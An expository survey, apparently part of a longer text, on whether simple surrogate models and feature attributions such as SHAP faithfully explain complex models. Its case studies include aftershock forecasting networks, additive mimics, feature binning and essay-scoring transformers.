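The weights were fairly stable whether fidelity was high or low, except on California. In one California split, SHAP ranked average household occupancy as the second most important feature, but its weight was −0.028 with a confidence interval from −0.122 to 0.066, so it is unclear whether higher occupancy raised or lowered the forest's estimates. The other four weights in that split were precise, but across all 20 splits the average interval was 1.7 wide, more than 20 times the average in that split. A few districts with extreme values could cause this, since the weights would depend on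 whether those districts were in the sample.

Kim and colleagues also prove that perfect fidelity doesn't guarantee stable weights. A linear model can perfectly mimic a model that adds two features, but if the features have correlation ρ, a small error in their measured relationship with the outputs can change the mimic's weights by 1/(1 − ρ) times as much, or 100 times if ρ is 0.99. This happens because when two features are nearly identical, x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ − x₂ give almost the same outputs.

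The proof doesn't fully describe what happens when the sample changes. If a model is exactly linear, fitting the mimic to any sample with enough distinct cases will recover the model's exact weights. But if fidelity is only near-perfect, the weights can vary widely between samples. Suppose the mimic explains 99% of the variance, the correlation between the two features is 0.999, and the remaining 1% behaves like random noise. On the standardized scale that Kim and colleagues use, both weights are about 0.5, and with 100 cases each has a standard error of about 0.22. One sample could easily give weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and the next could reverse them. None of the seven real datasets combined high fidelity with weights this unstable, but an analyst can check for the problem with little computation by refitting the mimic on resampled cases.

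### What an additive mimic leaves out

Additive mimics without pair terms can't represent how one feature's effect depends on another. *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) tested such mimics on neural networks trained on five real datasets.

| Dataset | Measure | Network | Additive mimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | RMSE (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.98 |
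| Loan risk scores | RMSE (lower is better) | 1.91 | 2.35 |
| Magic (telescope signals) | AUC (higher is better) | 0.941 | 0.908 |
| Pneumonia deaths | AUC (higher is better) | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| FICO loans | AUC (higher is better) | 0.794 | 0.794 |

In the bike data, rentals on working days peak between 7 and 9 in the morning and between 5 and 7 in the evening. At weekends, demand is low at those times and peaks around midday. An additive mimic has only one curve for the hour of the day, so it blends the two patterns and gets both wrong. Adding pair terms reduced the error from 0.98 to 0.60, which closes about three quarters of the gap to the network in squared error. Some of the remaining gap comes from combinations of three features, such as hour, working day and temperature.

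An interaction can also not show up in the curves at all. Tan and colleagues added the term x₁x₂ to a simulated outcome, with x₁ spread evenly between −1 and 1. The term makes the outcome rise with x₂ when x₁ is positive and fall with x₂ when x₁ is negative. These effects cancel out on average, so the mimic's curve for x₂ looked the same and gave no hint that the effect of x₂ can change direction. The mimic's fidelity did fall, with its typical error in reproducing the network rising from less than 0.1 without the interactions to 0.35. That drop is a warning, but it doesn't show which features are involved.

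On the pneumonia data, the mimic was as accurate as the network but didn't reproduce its predictions exactly. Their outputs typically differed by 0.35 in log-odds, which is the difference between, for example, a 10% and a 14% risk of death. A doctor looking at the mimic's AUC would have no reason to suspect this, because the two models rank patients about equally well.

Within these limits, the curves can reveal what a network has learned. Tan and colleagues trained one network on pneumonia records in which experts had sorted blood oxygen and breathing rate into ranges. They then fitted the mimic to the network's outputs, using the original measurements as inputs. The mimic's curves had steps at the edges of the experts' ranges. Its inputs did not include those ranges, so it could have learned them only from the network's outputs.

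Lenders expect the FICO network's output to fall as the time since an applicant last opened a credit account increases, but the mimic's curve rose. To check this diagnosis, Tan and colleagues set the feature to a range of values for every applicant and recorded the network's predictions. The output rose for 70% of applicants, so the curve correctly described the network's usual behavior, but not its behavior for the other 30%.

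## Aftershock prediction: better features for the simple model

Adding pair terms improved the additive mimic of the bike-rental network. Recoding a simple model's inputs, without changing its form, can also let it match a complex model. In a dispute over aftershock forecasts, a formula with one well-chosen input matched a network with 13,451 parameters.

Aftershocks are earthquakes that follow a large one, called the mainshock. Seismologists have reliable formulas for how quickly aftershocks become rarer, but forecasting where they will occur is harder. When a fault slips, it changes the stress in the surrounding rock. A common measure, the Coulomb failure stress change, estimates whether this pushes nearby faults towards slipping or holds them in place. It predicts little risk beside the fault that slipped and more risk beyond its ends.

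### A network with 12 inputs

In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018) divided the rock around 118 mainshocks into cells 5 km on each side. They calculated the stress change in each cell from published models of how the fault had slipped, then recorded whether the cell had an aftershock within a year.

The stress change at a point has six independent components. The network's 12 inputs were the absolute value of each component and the negative of that value, so they held only six different pieces of information. The network had six hidden layers of 50 units. DeVries and colleagues trained it on about three quarters of the mainshocks and tested it on the rest, where it had an AUC of 0.849. The Coulomb measure had an AUC of 0.583, even with the most favourable of four sign conventions for each slip model.

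To find a readable description of what the network had learned, they ran it on two idealized faults and compared its forecasts with 40 simple quantities, each rescaled and passed through an S-shaped curve. Three of these explained more than 98% of the variation in the network's output: the maximum change in shear stress, the von Mises criterion (a measure of how strongly stress distorts the rock) and the sum of the absolute values of the six components. On the real test earthquakes, the first two had AUCs of about 0.847 without the network.

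### One neuron instead of 13,451 parameters

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, replaced the network with a logistic regression, which is equivalent to a single unit of a neural network:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ x)))

Here x is the sum of the absolute values of the six stress components. Another version uses the distance from the cell to the rupture and the average slip on the fault, neither of which requires a stress calculation.

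| Model | Inputs | Fitted parameters | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coulomb measure | 1 | none | 0.583 |
| Deep network | 12 | 13,451 | 0.849 |
| Logistic regression on summed stress | 1 | 2 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression on distance and slip | 2 | 3 | 0.86 |

The two parameters in the third row don't affect its AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks the cells. With one input and a positive β₁, the formula always ranks cells in order of x, so the AUC of 0.85 comes entirely from the feature. The logarithm changes the probabilities but not the ranking. The Coulomb measure starts from the same stress tensor, so combining the tensor's components differently can produce nearly all of the improvement from 0.583 to 0.849.

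In the distance and slip model, the logarithms do affect the ranking, because they determine how the two inputs trade off. With distance r and slip d in metres, the fitted formula is

log-odds = 10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d

Doubling the distance halves the odds of an aftershock, and quadrupling the slip doubles them. The predicted probability falls to 50% about 24 km from the rupture for a fault that slipped by 1 metre, and at about 49 km for a slip of 4 metres. A linear formula without logarithms would lower the log-odds by the same amount for every extra kilometre from the fault. Seismologists already knew that this was wrong. Mignan (2019) explains in *Forecasting aftershocks* that they generally accept that aftershock density falls as a power of distance, which becomes a straight line after taking logarithms.

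None of these models is precise. Only 5.4% of the test cells that the distance and slip model rated above 50% had aftershocks. Fewer than 2% of the cells in the original training data had any, and DeVries and colleagues discarded many of the empty ones during training, which makes predicted probabilities much too high. Some of the AUC also comes from cells far below the fault, which are easy to classify. When they left out cells more than 5 km deeper than the rupture, the network's AUC fell to 0.833, slightly below the 0.838 for maximum shear stress.

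### The dispute over the data split

In *Stand Up for Best Practices* (2019), data scientist Rajiv Shah raised a different objection. He argued that the network's score was unrealistic because information about the test cases had reached the training data (data leakage). The network's AUC was much higher on the test set than on the training set. The accompanying code, *aftershocks issues*, also produced similar results with 1,500 rows of data instead of 4.7 million.

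DeVries and colleagues had split the data by mainshock, so slip models of the same earthquake always fell on the same side. They had also trained 20 more networks using only one slip model per mainshock. All 20 had AUCs of at least 0.78, and 18 did better than the single stress measures. Even with both precautions, two large earthquakes that struck close together within a year could share some cells and aftershocks yet end up on opposite sides of the split.

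However, a test score higher than the training score is weak evidence of leakage. Leakage would usually bring the two scores closer together, and a test score well above the training score suggests that the test earthquakes were easier. Ranking cells by maximum shear stress requires no training, so leakage can't affect its AUC of about 0.847 on the same test earthquakes. The network's score is almost identical, so leakage isn't needed to explain it. The network might still do worse than this single measure on fully separate earthquakes.

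Mignan told Synced that the network "was significantly overfitting" (*Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals*, 2019). That does not fit well with Shah's finding, because an overfitted model normally does better on its training data than on test data. The network had far more parameters than the task required, but that alone doesn't make it overfitted.

*Nature*, which had published the network, declined to act on Shah's complaint. According to Shah, the journal said the paper was mainly about gaining insight into the natural world and not about the details of algorithm design. Synced reports that DeVries and Brendan Meade, the senior author, told *Nature* that the concerns had no scientific foundation.

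*Nature* published a version of Mignan and Broccardo's comment in October 2019, with a reply from Meade. In the reply, which Synced quotes, Meade called the finding that a simpler model can closely approximate the network "a core result of our paper". This is fair, since the paper's abstract names the three simple stress measures. But Mignan and Broccardo point out that the same group had already obtained AUCs of about 0.85 from such measures in 2017, without a deep network. The network confirmed that the measures work, but the group did not need it to find them. The comparison with the Coulomb measure also made the network's advantage look much larger than it was.

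### What the match says about the network

The match suggests that the data, as DeVries and colleagues coded them, held little more about aftershock locations than the small models use. Aftershocks may still have complex patterns, because each cell was a separate row in the data and the network's inputs for it did not include the surrounding cells. *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)* (2019), a review by Mignan and Broccardo, contrasts these 12 inputs with the 65,536 in another study, which gave a network whole maps of seismicity. A network given whole maps might find more, but it would have only one map per mainshock to learn from, and Mignan warns that the study with 65,536 inputs had far too few examples.

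The coding also meant that the network could not have learned the Coulomb rule, even if the rule were correct. The Coulomb measure depends on the direction of the stress, because squeezing a fault shut and pulling it open have opposite effects, but the network received only the sizes of the stresses. Its forecast of high risk on all sides of the fault is therefore weaker evidence against the Coulomb theory than it first appears.

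A small model can match the network's accuracy, or even its outputs, without performing the same calculation. Suppose the stress change stretches the rock in one cell equally along two axes, while in another cell it stretches the rock along one axis and squeezes it by the same amount along the other. The network receives identical inputs for both cells, so it must assign them the same risk, but the von Mises value is about 1.7 times as large in the second. The network therefore can't be computing the von Mises criterion, even though that criterion explains more than 98% of the network's output on idealized faults. The same example rules out the maximum shear stress. Of the three measures, only the sum of sizes can be calculated from the network's inputs. All three are large near the fault and small far away, which may be why each fits so well.

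The distance and slip model is even less suitable as a description of the network, which received neither distance nor slip as an input and can respond to distance only through stress. Mignan and Broccardo compared the models' AUCs and maps of one earthquake, but not their outputs cell by cell. An analyst could compare the network's risk estimates for cells at the same distance from one rupture but with different stress changes. If the estimates differ widely, distance describes the network's behavior poorly.

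In other earthquake forecasts, a complex model can also look better than it is because the simple model lacks the same kind of feature. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) predicts the number of earthquakes in each cell of a map over a week. Its neural network beat a linear formula until the formula included a separate constant for each cell, to account for some places having more earthquakes than others.

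### SAFE: taking features from a complex model

Seismologists knew from decades of research that they should take the logarithm of distance. In most fields, nobody has such a rule for every feature. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Lifting Interpretability-Performance Trade-off via Automated Feature Engineering*, propose a method called SAFE that uses a complex model to find useful transformations. (They call the complex model the "surrogate", the reverse of the usual meaning.) It has four steps:

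1. Train a complex model on the real outcomes.
2. Trace its average response to each feature. To find the response at age 30, for example, set everyone's age to 30, leave their other features alone, run the model and average its outputs.
3. Cut the feature's range wherever the average response changes, and turn each interval into a yes-or-no feature. For features with categories, merge the categories that produce similar responses.
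4. Fit a simple model, such as a logistic regression, to the real outcomes using the new features.

The average in the second step is known as partial dependence:

f̄ᵢ(z) = (1/n) Σⱼ f(z, other features of case j)

A penalty on each extra cut keeps the number of intervals small. On a set of German credit records, SAFE divided loan duration at 12 and 30 months. Compared with the shortest loans, loans in the middle range added 0.58 to the log-odds and the longest loans added 1.11. The new formula had 25 parameters instead of 49, and AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.79.

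That result comes from one split of the data into training and test sets. Over ten splits, SAFE averaged 0.77 on these records, and plain logistic regression averaged 0.79. Gosiewska and Biecek tested the method on 30 datasets, and the results varied widely. The table shows AUCs for eight of these datasets, with tuned boosted trees as the complex model.

| Dataset | Plain logistic regression | Boosted trees | SAFE |
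|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Eye state from brain waves | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Speech sounds (phoneme) | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Breast cancer (wdbc) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Software log (mozilla4) | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Bank marketing | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Scene images | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

To two decimal places, SAFE had a higher AUC than plain logistic regression on nine of the 30 datasets, the same AUC on six and a lower one on 15. It tied with the tuned boosted trees on eight datasets and did worse on the other 22. Gosiewska and Biecek report no significant loss of AUC compared with the complex models, but their test does not pair the results by dataset, so the large differences between easy and hard datasets can hide a small loss that occurs on most of them.

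The failures are probably due to the third step. Each tree in these boosted models made only one split, so it used only one feature, and a sum of such trees is an additive model. The complex model therefore had no interactions that SAFE could have missed. In tic-tac-toe, each square contains a cross, a nought or nothing, and plain logistic regression predicts the result perfectly when these three values are encoded separately. If SAFE merges two of them, the simple model loses information it needs. Cutting a numerical feature into a few intervals can lose information in the same way.

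SAFE also loses interactions when the complex model does use them. In the artificial dataset monks-problems-1, the answer depends partly on whether two features match. A support vector machine had an AUC of 1.00, but SAFE reached only 0.71 with that machine as its guide, compared with 0.70 for plain logistic regression. SAFE averages over the values of the other features, which removes the pattern that makes the support vector machine accurate.

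### Taking interactions from a foundation model

*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called TabDistill. The complex model in TabDistill is TabPFN, a neural network already trained on many artificial tables. Given a new table of examples, TabPFN predicts the missing outcomes without further training.

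TabDistill hides different combinations of features from TabPFN and records how the prediction changes. With two features, the interaction is the prediction with both, minus the predictions with each alone, plus the prediction with neither. In the loan example from the first section, these predictions were 60%, 35%, 30% and 20%, so the interaction between missed payments and heavy debts is 15 percentage points. TabDistill estimates interactions for groups of up to three features in each case, then adds the groups that come up most often to an explainable boosting machine, which learns their shapes from the real outcomes.

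Jia and colleagues compared TabDistill with FAST, the usual pair search for these machines, and RuleFit, which takes combinations from the rules in a random forest. They used 35 datasets with numerical outcomes and 44 with categorical outcomes, all with fewer than 2,000 rows and ten features. The table shows the average ranks of nine methods, seven of them versions of TabDistill, by mean absolute error on the datasets with numerical outcomes. Lower ranks are better.

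| Interactions added | TabDistill | FAST | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 3.56 | 6.71 |
| 4 | 3.62 | 4.18 | 5.21 |
| 8 | 4.23 | 4.91 | 4.71 |

The choice of interaction matters most when the model can have only one. When it can have more, the methods probably find many of the same useful groups. TabDistill also usually ranked ahead on classification tasks, though FAST had a better average rank by AUC with five or six interactions. In a separate comparison of six models on numerical datasets, boosting machines with four TabDistill interactions had an average rank of 2.26, ahead of ordinary boosted trees at 3.30 but behind TabPFN at 1.63.

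Ranks can make small gains look large. On 1,538 ads for used Fiat 500s, the average price error was $536 with TabDistill's interactions, $540 with FAST's and $546 with RuleFit's. TabDistill did find a pattern involving longitude, latitude and model type that a pair search can't represent. The median price of non-sport cars was about $3,500 higher than that of sport cars in the two southern quarters of the map, but $4,300 higher in the north-east. These medians don't adjust for age or mileage, so different mixes of cars could explain part of the difference. Groups of three or more features are hard to plot, and one of the ten groups TabDistill chose here had four.

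### Does the new model describe the old one?

SAFE and TabDistill both produce outcome models. The complex model influences which features or interactions the simple model can use, but the real outcomes determine their weights. Suppose a complex lending model wrongly treats borrowers over 44 as safer. SAFE would split age at 44, then fit a weight near zero if older borrowers repay no more often. The simple model would be right about borrowers, but anyone who read it as a description of the complex model would miss that model's error.

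The intermediate results are better evidence about the complex model. SAFE's curves show that model's average response, and TabDistill's counts show which features TabPFN combines. However, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that TabPFN's spurious interactions can carry over. The counts also depend on the settings. When the search used 100 samples instead of 500, only 60% of the interactions TabDistill chose were the same.

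A complex model can even improve a simple one without supplying any features. Dhurandhar, Shanmugam and Luss (2020), in *Enhancing Simple Models by Exploiting What They Already Know*, retrain the simple model with a different weight on each training case:

weight = complex model's probability for the true class / simple model's probability for the true class

A case counts double if the complex model gives the right answer a probability of 90% and the simple model gives it 45%. If the ratio of these probabilities is extremely high, the method drops the case as too hard for the simple model to learn. On radar data from the ionosphere, this reweighting lowered a decision tree's error from 10.95% to 8.57%, close to the 8.10% of the boosted trees used to compute the weights. Training the tree to mimic the boosted trees' answers instead left its error at 10.95%. However, nothing in the reweighted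 tree's training requires it to give the same wrong answers as the boosted trees.

To describe a complex model with any of these competing simple models, an analyst would have to refit the simple model to the complex model's predictions. For the aftershock network, the analyst would fit the distance and slip formula to the network's risk estimates, then check how closely the two match on the test earthquakes.

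## Age in bins and essay scores: how recoded features change an explanation

SAFE cuts features into bins to make a simple model more accurate. Binning can also change the explanation of a complex model, even when the model's predictions stay almost the same. Two analysts can get different answers about how much age mattered to the same decision if one codes age in years and the other in ten-year bands.

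In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on census records from Virginia. They trained boosted trees to predict whether each of 46,144 people earned more than $50,000 and whether each of 25,524 people had public health insurance. They coded age in years, in bins of equal width and in bins with equal numbers of people. They started with four race categories (White, Black, Asian and other) and merged them in several ways, for example by putting White and Black people in one category and everyone else in another.

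In one set of experiments, the model was retrained on each coding of age. SHAP gave age less importance when there were fewer bins. In the feature rankings for some individuals, age moved by as many as 20 places, and where it had ranked first, it often fell three to five places. The income data have only eight features, so a move of 20 places is possible only if the ranking lists the categories of other features separately. That makes the changes in rank look larger than they would in a list of eight.

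In another set of experiments, Hwang and colleagues kept the model fixed and recoded only the inputs to the explanation. For one person, age in years had the largest SHAP value, 0.99. When they sorted ages into 12 bins and replaced each age with the median of its bin, the value fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth place, although both explanations added up to the same prediction. In the insurance data, merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero, and 98% of the explanations still added up to the model's original prediction. A vendor could exploit this by choosing age bins that hide a model's use of age. When the researchers chose bins this way, 89% to 97% of the explanations still matched the original predictions.

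### Why a bin removes credit

Suppose a lending model predicts the risk of default from age alone, and the data contain equal numbers of people aged 25, 35, 55 and 65. Because age is the only feature, SHAP attributes to it the whole difference between a person's predicted risk and the average risk of 25%. The lender then sorts ages into two bins, under 50 and over 50.

| Age | Risk, age in years | Credit to age | Risk, two bins | Credit to age |
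|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40% | +15 | 30% | +5 |
| 35 | 20% | −5 | 30% | +5 |
| 55 | 25% | 0 | 20% | −5 |
| 65 | 15% | −10 | 20% | −5 |

The 25-year-old and the 35-year-old now have the same input, so the model predicts the same risk for both. The explanation can no longer attribute a 20-point difference between them to age, and only the 10-point difference between the bins remains. For the 35-year-old, age now raises the predicted risk instead of lowering it. A lender that rejects applicants above 45% would approve all four people under either coding, so the change would not show in its decisions.

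Whether the second explanation is wrong depends on which model the lender uses. If the lender retrained the model on the two bins, a credit of +5 is correct, because the new model can't distinguish a 25-year-old from a 35-year-old. A model with more features might recover some of the lost information from, say, marital status. Its predictions would then barely change, but some of the credit would move from age to marital status.

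If the lender still uses the model trained on exact ages and bins ages only for the explanation, the explanation is unfaithful. The software might replace each age with the middle of its bin, 30 or 60. If the model predicts a 30% risk at age 30 and 20% at age 60, the numbers in the table stay the same. But the model gave the 25-year-old a risk of 40%, while the explanation accounts for a risk of 30%.

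Patel (2026) proves in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that this holds for SHAP in general. If a feature such as age is binned before it enters a fixed model, the SHAP values are exactly those the unchanged model would give for a person whose age is the middle of the bin, compared with other people whose ages have also been moved to the middle of their bins. In such cases, SHAP correctly explains the prediction for a slightly different person.

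### How large the change is for a typical person

Patel trained a random forest on the Adult dataset, a 1994 US census extract, to predict who earned more than $50,000. Patel then kept the forest fixed, binned age in six ways and compared the explanations for 120 people. SHAP relies on random sampling, so its values vary slightly between identical runs. Patel measured this noise and used it as a baseline for comparison.

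| Coding of age | Predictions that flipped | AUC | Median change in age's SHAP value | Change relative to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | – | 0.914 | – | – |
| 3 bins of equal width | 5.8% | 0.910 | 2.2 points | 59 times |
| 5 bins of equal width | 1.7% | 0.913 | 0.3 points | 9 times |
| 10 bins of equal width | 0.8% | 0.913 | 0.1 points | 3 times |
| 3 bins of equal size | 1.7% | 0.912 | 0.6 points | 17 times |
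| 5 bins of equal size | 3.3% | 0.913 | 0.4 points | 10 times |
| 10 bins of equal size | 0.8% | 0.913 | 0.1 points | 2 times |

The changes were far larger than the noise, but most were small in absolute terms. Even with three equal-width bins, the typical change was about 2 percentage points of predicted probability. The features' order of importance barely changed, and for a typical person the three most important features were the same under every coding.

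This is compatible with the moves of up to 20 places that Hwang and colleagues found, because 20 places is an extreme and Patel reports medians. Patel also counted each feature once, however many categories it had. The two results could both be true if coarse bins greatly change the explanation for some people, while most people's lists of top features change little. The sizes of the SHAP values are less reliable than the order of the features, which matters to anyone who tells an applicant how much age counted against her.

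LIME's values for age changed by more than its noise only with three bins. But that noise was about five times as large as SHAP's on a common scale, so this result doesn't make LIME the safer choice. LIME's software also sorts every numerical feature into four bins by default, so an analyst who leaves this on gets an explanation of binned features without having chosen any bins. Patel turned this binning off.

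### One feature in several columns

Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel prove in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) that recoding a numerical feature with a smooth, reversible transformation doesn't change its Shapley value, as long as the model still computes the same function. For example, income in dollars and the logarithm of income get the same Shapley value because they contain the same information. The result doesn't cover binned ages, because an exact age can't be recovered from "under 50".

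Splitting a category into yes-or-no columns, known as one-hot encoding, is reversible, but it can still change the credit. Suppose a model adds 12 points of risk for applicants who have missed a payment and rent their home. SHAP compares such an applicant with a homeowner who has never missed a payment. Neither fact raises the risk without the other, so each gets half the credit:

- Missed payment: 6 points
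- Housing: 6 points

Now suppose the data store housing in two columns, "rents" and "owns", and the model adds the 12 points only if the first is yes and the second is no. It makes the same predictions for every real applicant, but the extra risk now depends on three entries instead of two:

- Missed payment: 4 points
- Rents: 4 points
- Owns: 4 points

The two housing columns add up to 8 points instead of 6, which leaves the missed payment with 4 instead of 6. Amoukou and colleagues recommend treating all the columns for one categorical variable as a single feature when calculating Shapley values, which restores the split of 6 and 6. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls adding up the columns "a common misconception". Hwang and colleagues used this kind of sum to measure the importance of race, so some of the differences between their race codings may come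 from the number of columns in each coding.

### Features for models and features for people

Analysts often recode features to make explanations easier to read. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the form of the data that a model uses from the form that a person can reason about. A model of forest types might receive an elevation of 0.584, on a scale where zero is the average, while a forester would want 3,123 metres or "subalpine".

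Zytek and colleagues worked with social workers who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate, helped by a risk score from a linear model with more than 400 features. The model was simple in form, but its features confused the social workers, for example when an explanation included "role of child is sibling is FALSE". They preferred ages in groups such as infant, toddler and teenager, which correspond to stages of child development.

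Translating an explanation into features that are easier to understand can lower its fidelity. Turning 0.584 back into 3,123 metres loses nothing, but turning it into "subalpine" loses the difference between two places in the same zone. An arbitrary bin would lose the same information, even though the zone means more to a forester. Combining features can hide more. If a model raises its prediction by 5 points for noon sunlight and lowers it by 5 for morning sunlight, a combined feature called "light level" gets a credit of zero, although the model uses both. Zytek and colleagues give a more serious example, in which a reoffending model raises the predicted risk for Black defendants and the model's developer includes race in a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors".

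*Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents software that makes such translations automatically. The software restores the original values of rescaled features and adds up the credits of one-hot columns, though this sum can give the wrong total, as the housing example shows. When a model's input combines several original features, Pyreal may be unable to divide the credit among them, in which case it leaves the explanation in terms of the combined input.

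Zytek, Wang and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of house-price and student-performance models from 1 to 5. Among people who had not worked in real estate, those with little data experience rated the translated explanations 3.06 on average and the untranslated ones 2.40. Those with more data experience rated the untranslated versions slightly higher, at 3.01 compared with 2.73. The ratings measure how useful people found the explanations, not whether they drew correct conclusions from them.

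### A mimic of an essay scorer

A language model reads text rather than a table of named features, so an analyst who wants to explain it with such features has to invent them. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) did this for six essay scorers in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*. They trained a separate copy of DeBERTa, a language model, for each combination of three writing prompts and two traits. The traits were Expression, which covers an essay's development, organization and style, and Conventions, which covers grammar and usage. Each prompt had about 12,700 essays by students in grades 6 and 8. The models agreed well with human graders, with a quadratic weighted kappa between 0.78 and 0.89. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

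Hemenway and Wolfe then described each essay with 61 features, such as average sentence length, variety of vocabulary and word overlap between neighbouring sentences. They used these features to build four kinds of mimic.

| Mimic | Inputs | R² with DeBERTa's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | Averages of six groups of features, chosen by theory | 0.33–0.57 |
| Linear formula | Averages of clusters of correlated features | 0.26–0.55 |
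| Linear formula | Up to eight statistical factors | 0.43–0.86 |
| Random forest | All 61 features | 0.81–0.95 |

The random forest had the highest fidelity for all six scorers, even though Hemenway and Wolfe tested it on new essays and tested the linear formulas on the essays used to fit them. However, it had 100 trees, each up to ten levels deep with as many as 1,024 leaves, which is too large for a person to read. Only its features are readable, and Hemenway and Wolfe needed SHAP to find out which ones the forest relied on. Their account of DeBERTa therefore depends both on how well the forest imitates DeBERTa and on how well SHAP describes the forest.

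A readable mimic might have done nearly as well as the forest. The linear formulas received at most ten summary scores, so their low fidelity may be due to information the summaries left out. Hemenway and Wolfe did not try a linear formula or an additive model on all 61 features. Doing so would have shown how much of the forest's advantage comes from combinations of features that only a complex mimic can represent.

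### The share that the mimic misses

The forests left between 5% and 19% of the variance in DeBERTa's scores unexplained. Variance is measured in squared units, so the typical error is the square root of that share, or between 22% and 44% of the standard deviation of DeBERTa's scores. If the standard deviation is one point, the typical error is between 0.22 and 0.44 points, which could matter to a student near a grade boundary.

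Some of the missing share could come from patterns in the 61 features that the forest didn't learn. The rest must come from things in the text that the features don't capture, such as whether an argument makes sense. SHAP can't assign importance to a feature that isn't in the data, so a low ranking for grammar in the mimic is weak evidence that DeBERTa doesn't use grammar.

The explained share can also mislead. In a mimic of COMPAS, race can make up for a badly shaped age term. Similarly, essay length can stand in for grammatical errors that the 61 features measure badly, even if DeBERTa based its scores on the errors.

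### Why one trait matched the rubric and the other didn't

Hemenway and Wolfe checked whether the scorers rewarded the qualities that graders were supposed to reward under the rubric, the official scoring guide. One researcher listed the features that belonged to each trait in the rubric. Hemenway and Wolfe then took the 15 most important features in each forest and calculated what share of their total SHAP importance came from features listed for the trait being scored. The share was 90% to 95% for Expression but only 12% to 18% for Conventions.

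Taken at face value, this suggests that the Conventions models mostly scored something other than conventions. Hemenway and Wolfe give three possible reasons for the low match, and their data can't separate them:

- DeBERTa may really have relied on general signs of a good essay.
- The features may have measured grammar and punctuation too poorly.
- The researcher's list may have left out features that belong to the rubric.

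The second reason is plausible because Hemenway and Wolfe used crude grammar features rather than a full grammar checker. One feature counted repeated punctuation marks and misplaced spaces, and another checked only some cases of subject-verb agreement.

The list also accounts for much of the contrast between the traits. For each prompt, the two forests shared 75% to 90% of their 20 most important features, and "cohesion strength" ranked first in all six forests. It counted as a match for Expression, because that rubric covers organization, but not for Conventions. So two forests that rely on mostly the same features can get very different scores for matching their rubrics.

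The name "cohesion strength" is also misleading. The feature combines word overlap between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences, so a long essay can score highly without being especially cohesive. Another feature, "average word frequency", depends only on word length, not on how common the words are. Such readable names can make an explanation less faithful, because people will take them literally.

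Essay length could well explain the importance of cohesion strength. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, found a correlation of 0.73 between human scores and word counts in 1,000 essays from another collection. After they used 100 graded essays to convert word counts into scores, length alone reached a kappa of 0.688 on the remaining essays. The best of 18 open-weight language models reached 0.604 without training on graded essays. DeBERTa, unlike those models, was trained on human scores, so it could have learned to score longer essays higher.

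### Checks on the coding

An analyst can repeat an explanation under several reasonable codings, such as age in years, in five bins and in ten, and keep only the conclusions that hold under all of them. In the lending example, the conclusion that age raised the 25-year-old's risk still holds with two bins, but the conclusion that age lowered the 35-year-old's risk does not. Patel also recommends recording the coding with the explanation, since a SHAP value describes a feature under a particular coding.

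The analyst should rerun the explanation unchanged before attributing a difference to the coding. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP twice on the same rejected loan application with the same model, and the two lists of top three features had none in common. They drew a new random sample of 100 comparison cases for each run. Patel's noise was much smaller, perhaps because Patel seems to have used the same 40 comparison people throughout.

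Explanations based on different codings of age can agree and still share a flaw, so the analyst should also change the applicant's exact age and rerun the complex model. This test doesn't depend on any bins.

For the essay scorers, the analyst could split cohesion strength into word overlap and sentence count, refit the forest and see which of the two matters more to its predictions. Editing the essays would test DeBERTa directly. Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024) did this in *Beyond Agreement*, using DeBERTa and two similar models trained to score essays by English learners. They added spelling and grammar mistakes to some copies of the essays and shuffled the sentences in others. The models responded to the mistakes but had trouble detecting the loss of logical order.

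If Hemenway and Wolfe's scorers behave the same way, the feature names give nearly the opposite impression of what the models respond to. Shuffling the sentences within each essay would reduce the overlap between neighbouring sentences without changing their number. If DeBERTa's scores barely changed, the importance of cohesion strength would probably come from length.

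## Hidden spurious signals in images: tests of post-hoc explanations

Hemenway and Wolfe could check their essay scorers against 61 named features. An engineer who inspects an image network before a hospital starts using it may have no such list. The network might rely on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray instead of the bone, and she would need an explanation that draws her attention to a fault she isn't looking for.

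In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether post-hoc explanations can detect unknown spurious signals. They ran the kind of experiment that Chen and colleagues had proposed, planting false cues in the training images so that they knew which networks depended on those cues.

### Planting the signals

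Adebayo and colleagues used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of growth, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The spurious signal was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They added the signal to the training images of only one class, such as the hands of children before puberty, and trained a small network and a ResNet-50.

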